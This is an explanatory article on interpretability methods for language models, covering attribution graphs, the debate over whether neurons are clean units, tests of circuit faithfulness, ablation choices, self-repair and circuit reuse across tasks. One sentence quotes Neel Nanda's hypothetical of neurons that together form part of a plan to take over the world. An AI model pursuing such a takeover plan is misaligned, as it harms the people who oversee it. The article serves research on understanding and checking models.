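Lindsey and colleagues list structures they kept seeing as they studied more graphs. These observations are informal, without counts, and come from a biased sample, since the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The most general pattern is a progression from features that represent the words of the prompt, to more abstract features, to features that promote particular output words. The final token position usually has nodes at every depth, while earlier positions mostly have them only in the early layers. This suggests that attention often moves the needed information to the final position in early layers, and that much of the remaining computation happens there.

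As with Dallas, one node often influences another along several paths of different lengths. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reaches "basketball" through features for Jordan and also through a general "say a sport" path that the word "sport" activates. Some connections skip many layers. In arithmetic problems, features for the "=" sign in the first layer directly promote simple numbers as output. The cross-layer transcoder makes these long connections more prominent because its features can write to any later layer. The number of such connections in a graph therefore depends partly on the tool.

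A model often spreads information across many tokens or stores it at unexpected ones. The same feature may be active at many neighbouring tokens, with similar connections at each, which may help the model keep track of context. Line breaks, full stops and other punctuation often hold important information that has little to do with punctuation. For example, features for a harmful request are often active at the line break after it, and the model stores candidate rhymes at the end of a line of verse.

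Some circuits are on by default. In a conversation, features for the assistant's role activate "can't answer the question" features, and features for a familiar person or a question with a known answer switch them off. More puzzling circuits appear in late layers, where features become active just before a word and lower that word's score. One lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely answer. The team suspects these features regulate the model's confidence, much as Wang and colleagues guessed about negative name movers, but it doesn't know why they are so common.

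A feature's label in a graph may describe something irrelevant to the prompt. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only the state matters in the Dallas circuit. Most of a typical graph is "boring". When the model adds two numbers, for example, many features represent only that the text involves numbers or that a number should come next. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it gets the right sum.

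### Automatic grouping and other units

Sorting hundreds of features into supernodes by hand is slow, and two people may sort them differently. Probe prompting, a method from November 2025, automates the sorting. It runs the model on a set of related prompts that vary the concepts and the wording, records where each feature in the graph is active, and groups features with similar records. A feature that responds to Texas in every context would go with the other Texas features, while one that is active just before the name of a city would go into a "say" group. The groups then depend less on one reader's impression, although someone still has to choose which concepts to vary.

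Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to trace. In an ordinary transformer, almost every MLP neuron has some connection to every direction in the residual stream, so circuits have many small contributors. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes training models with most of their weights forced to zero. Each unit then has few connections, which researchers can follow without a transcoder. This method requires training a new model, so it doesn't by itself explain a model that people already use.

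Parameter decomposition starts from an existing model and splits up its weights instead of its activations. It expresses the weights as a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes one motivation for the method, which is that sparse features lose information about how concepts relate. For example, seven separate features for the days of the week would not capture the circle on which some models arrange them, but a method that works on weights might isolate the rotation from each day to the next as a single part.

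### The dispute over neurons

Most of this work assumes that a trained model's neurons are poor units of analysis and that superposition is the main reason. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote in an Anthropic research update that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence.

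Cammarata's best example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which *Zoom In* had presented as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. The new description is better than "cats and cars" because it also predicts what won't activate the neuron. A full account must also cover the cat legs that Olah and colleagues saw it respond to.

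Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that develop from its earlier ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might conclude that the meanings were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, the meanings would be unrelated and would share a neuron only because they rarely occur together.

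His main figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It counts "neuron poles", because a neuron's value can be positive or negative and the two signs can have different meanings. In the passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
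- about 7% have two related jobs
- 2–4% are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He calls the audit preliminary and the whole argument a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reported that the technical companion paper had not yet appeared.

In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the jump, but a change in what counts as interpretable could explain part of it. Mowshowitz warns against reading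 the numbers as a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%, which would also mix up two different models. He considers the essay a solid contribution that its more excited readers have oversold.

Some of those readers were at OpenAI, where one employee thought the essay might be seen someday as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him.

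The neuron belongs in the 90% only if "iy" and "do it yourself" are counted as one function with an offshoot rather than as two functions. An ingenious observer can find a common thread in almost any list, especially after seeing it, but an observer can also miss a real one. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about polysemanticity imagined a unit whose activity rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Both increase entropy, but someone who hadn't heard of entropy would see a mixture of two concepts. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter that was sympathetic to Cammarata but warned that he might well be wrong, makes a similar point with an invented neuron for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces.

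A stricter test would be to describe a neuron's role and then use that description to predict its activity on text that wasn't used to write it. The test should include weak activity, since Cammarata's claim allows weak activations to have other uses. Ameisen and colleagues had already found that neurons are easier to interpret the more active they are. An audit based mainly on strong responses could therefore be right about each neuron's main role and still miss much of what the neuron contributes to a circuit.

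If neurons do turn out to be good units, much of the method for tracing circuits would still work. Ameisen and colleagues note that attribution graphs can use MLP neurons instead of transcoder features and still produce useful insights. Such a graph would not imitate the MLPs, so it would not need error nodes to correct the imitation. Researchers would still need a way to work out what neurons do together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world, which accurate labels for the two neurons would not reveal.

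## Checking that a circuit explains the behaviour

A proposed circuit is a guess about which attention heads, neurons or features in a model do a task. Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit in GPT-2 small, and most later work uses some version of them. A circuit is faithful if it can do the task without the rest of the model. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing else.

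### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test faithfulness, an investigator disables everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the score

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Then

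(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. Now suppose the investigator removes the circuit and keeps everything else. If the circuit were the whole mechanism, the logit difference would fall to about 0.5. If it only falls to 3.0, the rest of the model recovers 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%, by itself. The model has a backup path to the answer, and the circuit is missing it.

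*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures completeness by removing the whole circuit in this way. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The gap was small when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole class, such as the name movers. But when they chose heads one at a time to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, compared with the full model's entire logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test despite being 87% faithful.

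To test minimality, they looked for a situation in which each head, taken individually, mattered. This often meant removing other heads first, since a backup head may do little until the heads it replaces are gone. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, and some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Faithfulness alone can favour the worse circuit. When Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative heads, the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while their complete circuit came within only 0.46. A circuit can also score above 1 by outperforming the full model, which is also an error if the aim is to explain what the model does. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the correct label, and a set of 189 did better than the full model. The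 larger set probably leaves out components that reduce this preference.

### The choice of ablation

To disable a component, an investigator has to put something in place of its output, and the score depends on what. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the usual choices on one scale. Take a neuron with a value of 5 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. A dose of +1 leaves it at 5, a dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the false statement. With invented averages, the scale looks like this:

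| Replacement | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Mean over general text | 4 | +0.5 |
| Mean over equal numbers of true and false statements | 3 | 0 |
| Resampled from the false statement | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

Zero ablation does more than remove this neuron's signal, because it moves the activation further than a false statement would. Replacing the activation with its mean over general text removes only half the signal. Two investigators using these two methods could therefore disagree about how much the neuron matters.

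Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this sort of disagreement in the circuit from GPT-2 small. The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads at chosen token positions. Resampling activations from sentences with other names gave lower scores. Ablating the connections between heads gave higher scores, and the median was well over 100% in the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Scores also varied widely from one prompt to the next.

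Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the model, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so under that ablation the connection is not part of the circuit. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three found it perfectly once it was defined using the same ablation as the searches.

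The choice of ablation therefore depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if that includes why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it is only which name the model outputs.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss of one. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that layers also compensate for one another in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found self-repair in many of them, though it was usually partial.

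When a model self-repairs, removing the main components hurts performance only a little, but removing the backups as well hurts it disproportionately. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers and the eight backups together, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues propose measuring each head's effect before and after removing the known heads, and looking for heads whose effect grows. This method identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was detecting more than general disruption. Adding the heads it found cut the circuit's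 incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that the backups switch on at all. They argue that a component that appears to compensate for a removed signal was already pushing against that signal, and pushes less when there is less of it to oppose. A dormant backup should do nothing until most of the signal has gone, while a counterweight of this kind should change in proportion to the amount removed. In four chat models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded in a roughly straight line. Lines fitted to three removal amounts also predicted the results at amounts in between. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach behaved as counterweights.

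If they are right, these heads influence every ordinary run, so they belong in an account of how the undamaged model works. But the team chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so we can't tell from this sample how much of self-repair in general works this way.

### Patches that create unnatural activations

A patch can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the activations along two directions always rise and fall together in ordinary text, and an investigator raises only one. A later neuron that fires only when the two differ might then produce the predicted output. The experiment would look like a success, although the model never uses that neuron for the task.

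*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers treat the new activation like a natural one. Researchers disagree about how often the shift does harm. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), one group showed that patching part of an activation can work through a normally dormant pathway, and another questioned how common this is.

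A patching result may be misleading if the patched activation lies unusually far from any the model produces on real text, or if the effect appears only when the intervention is extremely strong. Taking replacement values from real prompts helps, although mixing values from two prompts can still create a combination that neither would produce. Some researchers also train a second model on natural activations and use it to move edited activations closer to natural ones.

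### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check separately for "first only" and "second only". Both methods give the same outputs, so no test of behaviour can show which one the network uses.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Passing the usual tests therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one, though we can't infer from networks this small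 how common the problem is in language models.

Separately trained networks can also behave identically but differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

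In language models, the usual sign of a problem is that the circuit changes with the prompts used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one popular automated method finds markedly different circuits for paraphrased prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recovered differently structured circuits that carried out the same computation, so a different circuit doesn't always mean the model has changed its method. An investigator can repeat the search on new and reworded prompts to see which parts of the circuit persist, then look for an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results.

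A circuit can be consistent across examples of a task without being specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found such consistency in circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, largely because circuits for different tasks contained the same MLPs. A circuit should therefore also differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

### When causal abstraction becomes empty

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Mueller and colleagues give the example of 17 + 25, where someone adding by hand would carry a 1. If the carry came from 30 + 47 instead, it would be 0 and the answer would be 32. To test the network, a researcher runs it on 17 + 25 but replaces the activations thought to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47. If the network also outputs 32, that supports the hypothesis. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such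 swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The test needs a map that links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if this map can be any non-linear function, the test becomes uninformative, because a powerful enough map can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. In effect, the map did the computation that the investigator credited to the network.

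Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but may miss information that a model stores non-linearly. With any map, investigators can run the same test on an untrained network. If the untrained network also passes, the result is little evidence about the trained one.

### Features from untrained transformers

Sparse autoencoders need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe what activated each feature, then scored each description by how well it could be used to tell real activations from false ones.

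In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of both versions about equally well by common measures. Another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scored close to chance on the descriptions. The random transformers therefore seem to have kept some of the structure already in text, which the autoencoders then found.

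Features in random models, however, tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned, though they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models. They call for null models, systems that lack the property of interest, to measure what score a method gets without it.

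As a related control, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts frozen at random values. The ordinary autoencoders explained significantly more of the variance in the activations in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at finding known concepts in only 21 and at changing the model's behaviour in only 20.

### What attribution graphs leave out

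These doubts about features also apply to attribution graphs, which have three further limits. The first is that they contain error nodes, which stand in for whatever the transcoders miss. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for building these graphs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, so roughly a fifth of the traced influence from prompt to output passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a worse case from a related method that uses sparse autoencoders. The circuits that its developers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

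The second is frozen attention, which leaves out the most interesting part of an induction head, how it finds the earlier occurrence of a word. Finally, each graph covers one prompt, so it can't show whether the model would use the same route if someone reworded the question.

The best reason to trust the graphs is that researchers test them in the original model, where no error node guarantees the result. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they replaced Texas features with California ones. Such a test is more convincing when researchers also intervene on the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers as a control, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

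This is good evidence for the connections that researchers test. It doesn't show that the graph is complete, because a swap can succeed even if there is a backup path that nobody has looked for. Researchers also often boost or suppress features well beyond their normal values, which brings back the problem of unnatural activations.

### Results on shared benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues built MIB because researchers had mostly tested their methods on different tasks with different metrics. The circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models. It measures faithfulness for circuits that range from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better, and faithfulness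 above 1 also counts as an error.

The best method overall was EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, with the worst result on hard science questions, while random circuits scored about 0.7. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark and reports gains from combining methods and from discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used a different gradient-based method and achieved the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

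CPR is harder to interpret because a circuit can score above 1, which is the score for matching the full model at every size. The competition's best result on indirect objects in GPT-2 was 2.43. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of the CPR lead of a more recent method, Matryoshka Attribution, came from circuits overshooting the full model. These circuits help find what promotes an answer, but they describe the model's normal behaviour poorly.

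MIB also has a track for locating concepts inside activations, where sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vectors. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but most of them are not the MLP neurons that Cammarata audited, so the result doesn't settle that dispute.

A circuit with high faithfulness might still be the wrong one, and this can be checked directly only in a model whose circuit is known. MIB includes such a model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to solve the indirect-object task in a specified way. The best method scored 0.81 at recovering the known circuit's connections, where 0.5 is chance. Patching each connection individually scored only 0.28, although the same method had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that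 testing connections one at a time misses their combined effects.

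## Testing whether a circuit pattern recurs

A circuit can pass every test of faithfulness and still be specific to the prompts on which researchers found it. To call it a motif, they have to find it again elsewhere, which can mean three things. A model may use the same heads for a second task. Different heads, perhaps in another model, may carry out the same steps. Or two circuits may share only a pattern of connections, such as a feedforward loop, while one deals with cities and the other with harmful requests.

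| What recurs | Evidence needed | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The same heads or neurons matter causally in both tasks, and unrelated tasks share fewer of them | Chance overlap between large circuits; a shared answer format |
| Algorithm | Components with the same roles pass information on in the same order | Role labels from standard tests that don't fit the task at hand |
| Wiring shape | The pattern is more common than in suitable random graphs | Random graphs that break a rule the real graph has to obey |

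### The same heads in a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether GPT-2 uses its indirect-object circuit for other tasks. They chose a seemingly unrelated second task, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Small does poorly at this, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, and identified both circuits by path patching.

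Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to steer the heads that copy the answer, which the team calls mover heads. Between these steps, the indirect-object circuit uses inhibition heads, while the colour circuit uses "content gatherer" heads, which pass on the identity of the object in the question and so steer the mover heads towards its colour. When the team stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

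The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. For comparison, the team also studied a task in which the model gives a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. The circuit for this task has 18 components, of which 4 are also in the coloured-objects circuit and 3 in the indirect-object circuit. The 4 shared with the coloured-objects circuit are 22% of the 18, but only about 10% of all the components in those two circuits combined, which is how the 78% was measured.

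The 78% figure is probably far above average, because Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy. They also caution that researchers have no agreed rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit. The figure depends on their choice to keep the top 2% of heads at each step.

The same heads can do different things in two tasks, so Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the heads would interact in the same way. On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three listed colours but picks the right one only half the time. Its inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

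The researchers had given those heads the information about which colours were wrong, so some improvement was expected. The mover heads' behaviour is better evidence. Changing the inhibition heads reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7 percentage points on average and roughly tripled their contribution to the right answer, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The link between inhibition heads and movers therefore works on colours as well as names, even though the model doesn't use it well without intervention.

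Two tasks may also share heads only because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes selecting heads on problems written in symbols and testing them on problems in ordinary language. The heads still had an effect, which supports partial reuse. But both versions ended in a yes or no, so the shared heads might have handled the answer rather than the evidence. The paper warns against assuming either reuse or failure in a new setting. It cites a study in which a model reused the indirect-object circuit on altered prompts but added input connections.

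### Overlap between circuits for string tasks

It is hard to say how much two circuits ought to overlap when nobody knows how the tasks are related. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer, with 58 million parameters, on ten ways of editing strings. Six of them take a single string. Applied to "A B C D", they give:

| Operation | Output |
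|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, the team trained a mask that kept as few individual activations as possible while still matching the full model's output. The mask replaced the other activations with their averages. The team measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of activations in both divided by the number in at least one. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while reverse, swap and shift scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with one another.

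These figures should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. The largest circuit kept 39% of the model's activations, and two random sets of that size would score 0.24. Smaller random sets would score less, so the same overlap is stronger evidence of recurrence when the circuits are small.

Circuits with high overlap couldn't always do each other's tasks. The reverse, swap and shift circuits had high overlap but did worse on other tasks than several circuits with less overlap. Reuse also depended on the direction of the test. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy. The copy circuit couldn't repeat strings, even though that only requires copying them twice. The copy circuit was the smallest, and most of it was also in the other circuits.

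Averaging over a whole output can hide a complete failure. On the swap task, the copy circuit's agreement with the full model was 0.64 across all tokens, but only 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different results. Copying and swapping both leave the middle of the string unchanged, so the copy circuit could agree with the full model there without swapping anything.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by taking their union, which keeps every activation in either circuit. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo a string, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reached 33% on the shift task. Combining circuits also lowered accuracy in some cases. The reverse circuit had 96% accuracy on its own task, but its union with the swap circuit had only 45% on that task.

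The team sees the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. But a union also restores more of the full model, which already performs all six of these operations with over 95% accuracy. Adding the same number of random activations would be a useful control. If that also made echoing possible, the combination of repeat and reverse would matter less. Even if a union works, the model may not combine those two operations when it echoes a string on its own.

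### The same algorithm in different heads

Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the answer in each of their two tasks, and found less overlap in larger versions of GPT-2. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten heads from XL's indirect-object circuit acted as movers on both tasks, and another acted as a negative mover on both. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so someone who looked only for shared heads would conclude that the tasks had little in common. This comparison covered only the last step of each circuit, though, so it doesn't show that the whole algorithm was the same.

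Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested the algorithm more fully in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using up to 154 snapshots of each model taken over 300 billion tokens of training. At each snapshot, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on four simple tasks, including identifying indirect objects.

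Attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped functioning as one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head lost that function just as another head was gaining it. The model's performance stayed roughly level throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out the final indirect-object circuit in the 160-million-parameter model and scored each of its three steps. The score is the damage from breaking one connection, divided by the damage from breaking everything that could feed the same heads. In a made-up example, if breaking the input from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and breaking all the name movers' inputs from earlier heads lowers it by 2.0, the step scores 60%.

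Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed stable and were generally above 50%, even as individual heads joined and left it. They were above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and copy-suppression heads produce the answer. Larger Pythia models scored similarly, although they use duplicate-token heads and the 160-million-parameter model doesn't. Pythia's copy-suppression heads help by making the wrong name less likely, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely.

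This is good evidence that a circuit can survive the replacement of its parts. But the team derived the scores from one model's final circuit, so the scores measure whether those three steps still matter and could miss a step that exists only in another model. All the Pythia models also share an architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues expect that circuits may be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms.

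They also found that larger models tend to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of nodes. An overlap score between circuits of different sizes can therefore be low even when the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one.

Features can also be tested for recurrence across models. To show that two models share a feature for Texas, an investigator could run both on the same text, look for features that respond to the same passages, and then check that changing each feature has a similar effect on its own model. Matching responses alone would be weak evidence, because both models process the same text. As with sparse autoencoders, an untrained transformer is a useful control. A trained model should match another trained model better than it matches an untrained one.

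Comparisons like this are becoming easier to run. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool for repeating interpretability studies on different models. Its developer, Zach Goldfine, has used it on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families for a draft replication of an Anthropic study of emotion concepts.

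### Counting wiring patterns

A motif in Milo and colleagues' sense can recur even if the nodes have nothing in common. To look for one, a researcher takes every set of three nodes in a graph, records which connections exist among them and counts how often each of the 16 possible patterns occurs. This is called a triad census. The researcher then makes many randomised versions of the graph, known as the null model, and calculates

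Z = (observed count − null mean) / null standard deviation

Take four nodes with the connections A→B, A→C, B→C, B→D and C→D. They contain two feedforward loops and two chains:

| Nodes | Connections | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A→B, B→C, A→C | Feedforward loop |
| B, C, D | B→C, C→D, B→D | Feedforward loop |
| A, B, D | A→B, B→D | Chain |
| A, C, D | A→C, C→D | Chain |

A common null model shuffles the connections but keeps the number of incoming and outgoing connections at each node. For the graph with nodes A, B, C and D, only one other graph has the same numbers. It replaces A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B. Because B→C remains, B and C now connect to each other, forming a mutual edge. The shuffled graph contains no feedforward loops and no chains.

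If the two graphs are equally likely, the null model has an average of 1 loop with a standard deviation of 1, so

Z = (2 − 1) / 1 = +1

The chains also score +1. Sets of three nodes with a mutual edge occur twice in the shuffled graph and never in the original, so they score −1. Loops and chains seem to be overrepresented in the original graph, and mutual edges underrepresented.

Now suppose that A, B, C and D are in successive layers of a transformer. Within a forward pass, information can't go from C back to B, so the shuffled graph is impossible. That leaves only the original graph, so the standard deviation is zero and the Z-score is undefined. The loops looked unusually common only because the comparison included a graph that no transformer could produce.

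### A census of 99 attribution graphs

Michael J. Kenney applied this method to transformers in an unreviewed LessWrong post, *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under the site's rule against text written with heavy use of a language model. We can't judge whether the analysis is right from that rejection, or from Lin and colleagues featuring Kenney's tool in a list of community projects in April 2026.

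Kenney took 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, and made 1,000 randomised versions of each. The graphs covered arithmetic, code, factual recall, safety and other kinds of prompt. He reports these results:

| Pattern | Average Z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | +25.7 | Enriched in all graphs |
| Chain | +19.8 | Enriched in 97% |
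| Five patterns with mutual edges | −15 to −17 | Depleted in 99–100% |
| Three-node cycle | Not given | Depleted in 98% |

He concludes that the graphs share a "universal structural backbone" whatever the task. According to the post, the null model kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing connections and allowed connections only from earlier to later layers, but the scores don't fit that description.

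A graph whose connections all run forward can't contain a cycle or a mutual edge. If the randomised graphs had followed the same rule, they wouldn't have contained any either, and these patterns could not have appeared depleted. The strongly negative scores suggest that the randomised graphs included backward connections, as in the four-node example.

The positive scores point to the same problem. In a forward-only graph, every two-step route X→Y→Z is part of a feedforward loop if X also connects directly to Z, and is a chain if it doesn't. The number of such routes through a node is its number of incoming connections times its number of outgoing ones, so

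loops + chains = Σ (incoming × outgoing)

In the four-node graph, B contributes 1 × 2 and C contributes 2 × 1, for a total of 4. A null model that keeps the direction and every node's counts of incoming and outgoing edges also keeps this total. Each extra loop therefore means one fewer chain. The Z-scores for loops and chains must then be equal in size and opposite in sign, but Kenney's are both positive.

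At one point, Kenney describes the chain as one node that sends to two others, which is a fork. Reading the chain as a fork wouldn't explain the result, because the same null model also fixes the total number of loops and forks. Either the code didn't enforce the forward direction, or Kenney calculated the scores differently from how he describes.

Feedforward loops may still be more common in attribution graphs than chance would predict, but these scores can't establish that. In a forward-only graph, any three nodes that are all connected to one another form a feedforward loop, because they can't form a cycle. A dense graph will therefore contain many of these loops. The graph with the most connections had 31,265, among at most 433 nodes, so at least a third of all possible pairs of nodes were connected.

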